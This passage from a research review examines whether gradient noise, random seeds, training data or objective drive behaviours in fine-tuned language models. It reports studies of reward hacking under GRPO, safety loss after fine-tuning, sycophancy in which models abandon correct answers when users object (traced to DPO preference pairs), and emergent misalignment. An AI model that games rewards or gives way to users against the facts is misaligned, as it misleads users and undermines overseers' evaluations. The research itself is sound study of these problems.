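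When Li, Pandey and Chen repeated the experiment with ordinary GRPO, which samples its answers, hacking again increased with the number of questions that shared the wrong answer. The shared wrong answer became clearly more common under GRPO, but also without sampling, both under plain SGD and under Adam, the optimizer used for the results above, at the next higher learning rate. Noise may affect how much a model hacks at a given learning rate, but it wasn't necessary for hacking. Results also varied between seeds without noise. With exact gradients at the selected learning rate, the ten final hack fractions for the shared answer ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and those differences must have come from the starting models.

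## Sycophancy and bias: the shares of data, objective and random seed

The main alternative to the idea that gradient noise shapes behaviour is that behaviour depends almost entirely on the data and the training objective, while noise only makes individual runs vary around the same result. If so, runs that differ only in their seed should behave very similarly, and changing the data or the objective should affect behaviour much more than changing the seed.

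### Repeating a run with another seed

A new seed changes the random draw of the noise but not its size or structure, so the spread between seeds doesn't show what more noise would do. Suppose five runs at batch size 16 all refuse 90% of harmful requests and five runs at batch size 256 all refuse 95%. The spread between seeds is zero at both batch sizes, yet batch size changes the refusal rate by five points.

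In fine-tuning, the seed often also sets the starting values of the LoRA adapter. Even fixing every seed doesn't make runs identical. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several studies in which runs with the same seeds diverged because of tiny differences in how the hardware did the calculations or one tiny change early in training.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much refusal varies with the random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the harmless instructions in Dolly and Alpaca, training each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five passes through the data. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share was 0.73 or 0.82 depending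 on the seed.

Some of that gap may come from the random sampling of the models' answers during the test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that changing only the sampling seed and temperature (how random the sampling is) changed the verdict on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model. But for a share near 0.78 measured over 440 requests, random sampling produces a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points. Five runs with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically span about 9 points, so differences in training probably contributed too.

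The data had a larger effect. Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful on average. Fraser and colleagues then had Llama write its own answers to the same questions and fine-tuned it on those, again with five seeds. The fine-tuned Llama was only slightly less safe than the original model, and after one pass through its own Dolly answers it was safer than the original.

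Fraser and colleagues designed this comparison to test the data, but it also provides evidence about gradient noise. When a model samples answers from its own probabilities, the gradients that would make each answer more likely average to zero. With 14,624 such answers and batches of 64, the noise at the start of training is typically about 15 times as large as the full gradient. Adam-type optimizers still take sizeable steps when the gradient is mostly noise. The small loss of safety therefore suggests that ordinary gradient noise does little damage by itself. This argument is only approximate if the sampling favoured the model's most likely answers, and it weakens on later passes through the data, as the model starts to learn the specific answers.

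Individual answers can also change from seed to seed while the average stays stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by about half a percentage point or less, but two runs typically disagreed on 5% of the questions. Similarly, two chat models with equal refusal rates may refuse different requests.

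### Where cognitive biases come from

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 such biases in language models. To test for anchoring, they asked a model how much to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. They scaled the difference between the answers to a score from −1 to 1.

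In one study, researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its original instruction data and on the other's. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave twelve models. Some biases were stable across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on knowledge questions.

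Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and compared the distances between models. Models that shared a pretrained model were on average 11% closer together than models that did not. Sharing instruction data made them 4% closer, and random groupings gave a difference of 1%. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but most of the distance remained between models with the same pretraining. Instruction data, seeds and measurement error could account for much of that remaining distance.

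OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and pretraining objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining data. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike, showed the same pattern. But each model was pretrained only once, so chance during pretraining could have caused some of the biases. Researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with other seeds to find out.

### Sycophancy from preference data

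Giving up a correct answer when the user objects is the form of sycophancy with the best evidence about its origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model families. This behaviour was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every model with further training.

Theory offers a reason that doesn't involve gradient noise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Whether agreement rises depends on the covariance, under the original model, between agreeing with the user and earning reward. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then normalizes, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of training.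 If a share $p$ of answers agree with the user, then for small $\beta$ that share rises by approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}),$$

where the bars denote average rewards. If 20% of answers agree and earn 0.5 more on average, a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the share by about 0.8 percentage points. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proves for a simplified class of models that standard preference training leads to reliance on spurious features even with unlimited data.

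*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

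DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model gave way 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone made OLMo give way more than a third of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56.3% to 39.3%.

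A student can learn to give way without seeing an example of it. If one teacher writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the first teacher's probability of giving an answer to the second's. A student can earn this reward by copying anything that distinguishes the first teacher, including a readiness to give way. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students, each on a different pair of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Because each pair had only one student, the rest could come from seeds or from other differences between teachers.

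The objective also affected the rate. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers produced rates of 32.4% to 44.5%, although some of these students often failed to give a recognizable answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced only 21.3%, even with a learning rate five times DPO's.

### A signal spread across the dataset

Blank and colleagues could not find a small group of examples responsible for the sycophancy. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a multi-turn conversation, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. Chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a standard attribution method ranked as most responsible didn't reduce sycophancy.

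Gradient noise is unlikely to hide a signal like this in a long training run. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards giving way by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 pairs, the total push and the typical noise are both 100. Over 100,000 pairs, the push is 1,000 and the noise is about 316. To a first approximation, how the pairs are divided into batches makes no difference.

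The measurements are consistent with this. Students trained on random samples of 10,000 pairs gave way 14.3% of the time, compared with 33.0% for 100,000 pairs. But because training used one pass and batches of 128, the larger sample also meant about 780 updates instead of 78, so either the extra data or the extra training could explain the rise.

The effect also depends on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues ran a second test in which the user named a wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer. Tülu 3 is another open model. The two Qwen models wrote the "teacher pairs".

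| Model | User only objects | User names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3, teacher pairs swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 before DPO | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3, developers' own DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, DPO on teacher pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

When the user named an option, DPO hardly changed OLMo's rate, which was already near its maximum. The teacher pairs made Tülu 3 more sycophantic on one test and less on the other. The data clearly changed a behaviour, but these results don't show a general disposition to defer to users.

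### No direct test of training settings

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of batch size, learning rate or optimizer on sycophancy. Studies usually vary the data and keep these settings fixed. For example, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth increased sycophancy, but used one batch size and one learning rate for all its open models.

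The closest evidence is incidental. Blank and colleagues trained 24 students on samples of 25,000 pairs at three learning rates, all at least 60 times the rate in their main experiments. All 24 were less sycophantic than the two students trained on equally large samples with the main settings. However, the 24 students were also trained with LoRA, larger batches, eight passes instead of one, and only the first 20 tokens of each answer. Any of these could explain the difference.

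### Task, domain and pretraining in emergent misalignment

Training data also strongly affect how far emergent misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a request from the task. They wrote harmful answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on each of the twelve combinations, tested it on all twelve, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

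Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. The training task also affected how much misalignment appeared overall. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the average rate across all tests ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring. When the same models were grouped by training subject, the average ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%. This may be partly because some requests leave little room for an answer that is both harmful and coherent.

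To control pretraining as well, Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". In one experiment, they trained a model to give the other answer, then fine-tuned it on the "misaligned" one for a single task and domain. After ten updates, the "misaligned" answer was 84 to 93 percentage points more common on that task in all five domains, including one that shared almost nothing with the training domain. On other tasks, the increase ranged from almost nothing to 78 points.

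The share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining mattered mainly when the model found the task hard. As that share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the average rate at which the model gave such answers outside the fine-tuned combination rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. Neither kind of answer is actually harmful, so these results describe how a learned choice spreads rather than how harmful content spreads.

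Askin and colleagues found that changing the training objective changed the rate of misaligned answers by about 10 percentage points. They used misaligned models as teachers and trained students on harmless prompts. Llama students that imitated the teachers' filtered answers gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time. When the students wrote their own answers and the teachers scored each token, the rate was 41.2%. Both methods used the same batch size and number of updates, but their learning rates were tuned separately. The gap was similar for Qwen and OLMo.

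All the fine-tuning runs on natural language used a single seed. Chance is very unlikely to explain a range of 38 points between tasks, but it could easily explain a range of 2 points between subjects. These experiments also don't compare data and noise fairly, because swapping chosen and rejected answers is an extreme change to the data, while a new seed leaves the size and structure of the noise unchanged. A fairer comparison would vary the noise scale widely, with enough runs at each level to distinguish its effect from chance.

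### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose runs vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 percentage points, roughly what Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case implies, and an experimenter wants to detect a difference $\delta$ of 5 points between two batch sizes. With $n$ runs at each batch size, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, $\delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

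$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 16}{25} \approx 10.$$

The experimenter also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs, which raises the requirement to about 11 runs at each batch size, or 22 in total. The table shows what the experimenter can achieve with other numbers of runs.

| Runs per setting | Chance of detecting a 5-point difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
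|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 12.3 points |
| 5 | 41% | 8.1 points |
| 11 | 80% | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 97% | 3.6 points |

Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds per setting, and Fraser and colleagues used five. That is enough to detect large effects of data, but usually not a 5-point effect of noise. Askin and colleagues ran each setting only once in their experiments on natural language, so they could not estimate the spread across seeds. Even if the setting had no effect, single runs of two settings would differ by 5 points or more about 38% of the time.

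Testing each model more thoroughly doesn't measure the variation between training runs. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method of safety training, sampled five answers per prompt from models that were already trained, because retraining several models with several seeds was too expensive. This measures only the randomness of each model's answers.

The required number of runs depends heavily on the spread. If the standard deviation is 2 points instead of 4, four runs per setting are enough to detect a 5-point difference. Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case probably overstates the usual spread, so experimenters should measure it for the model and test they are using before deciding how many runs to do.
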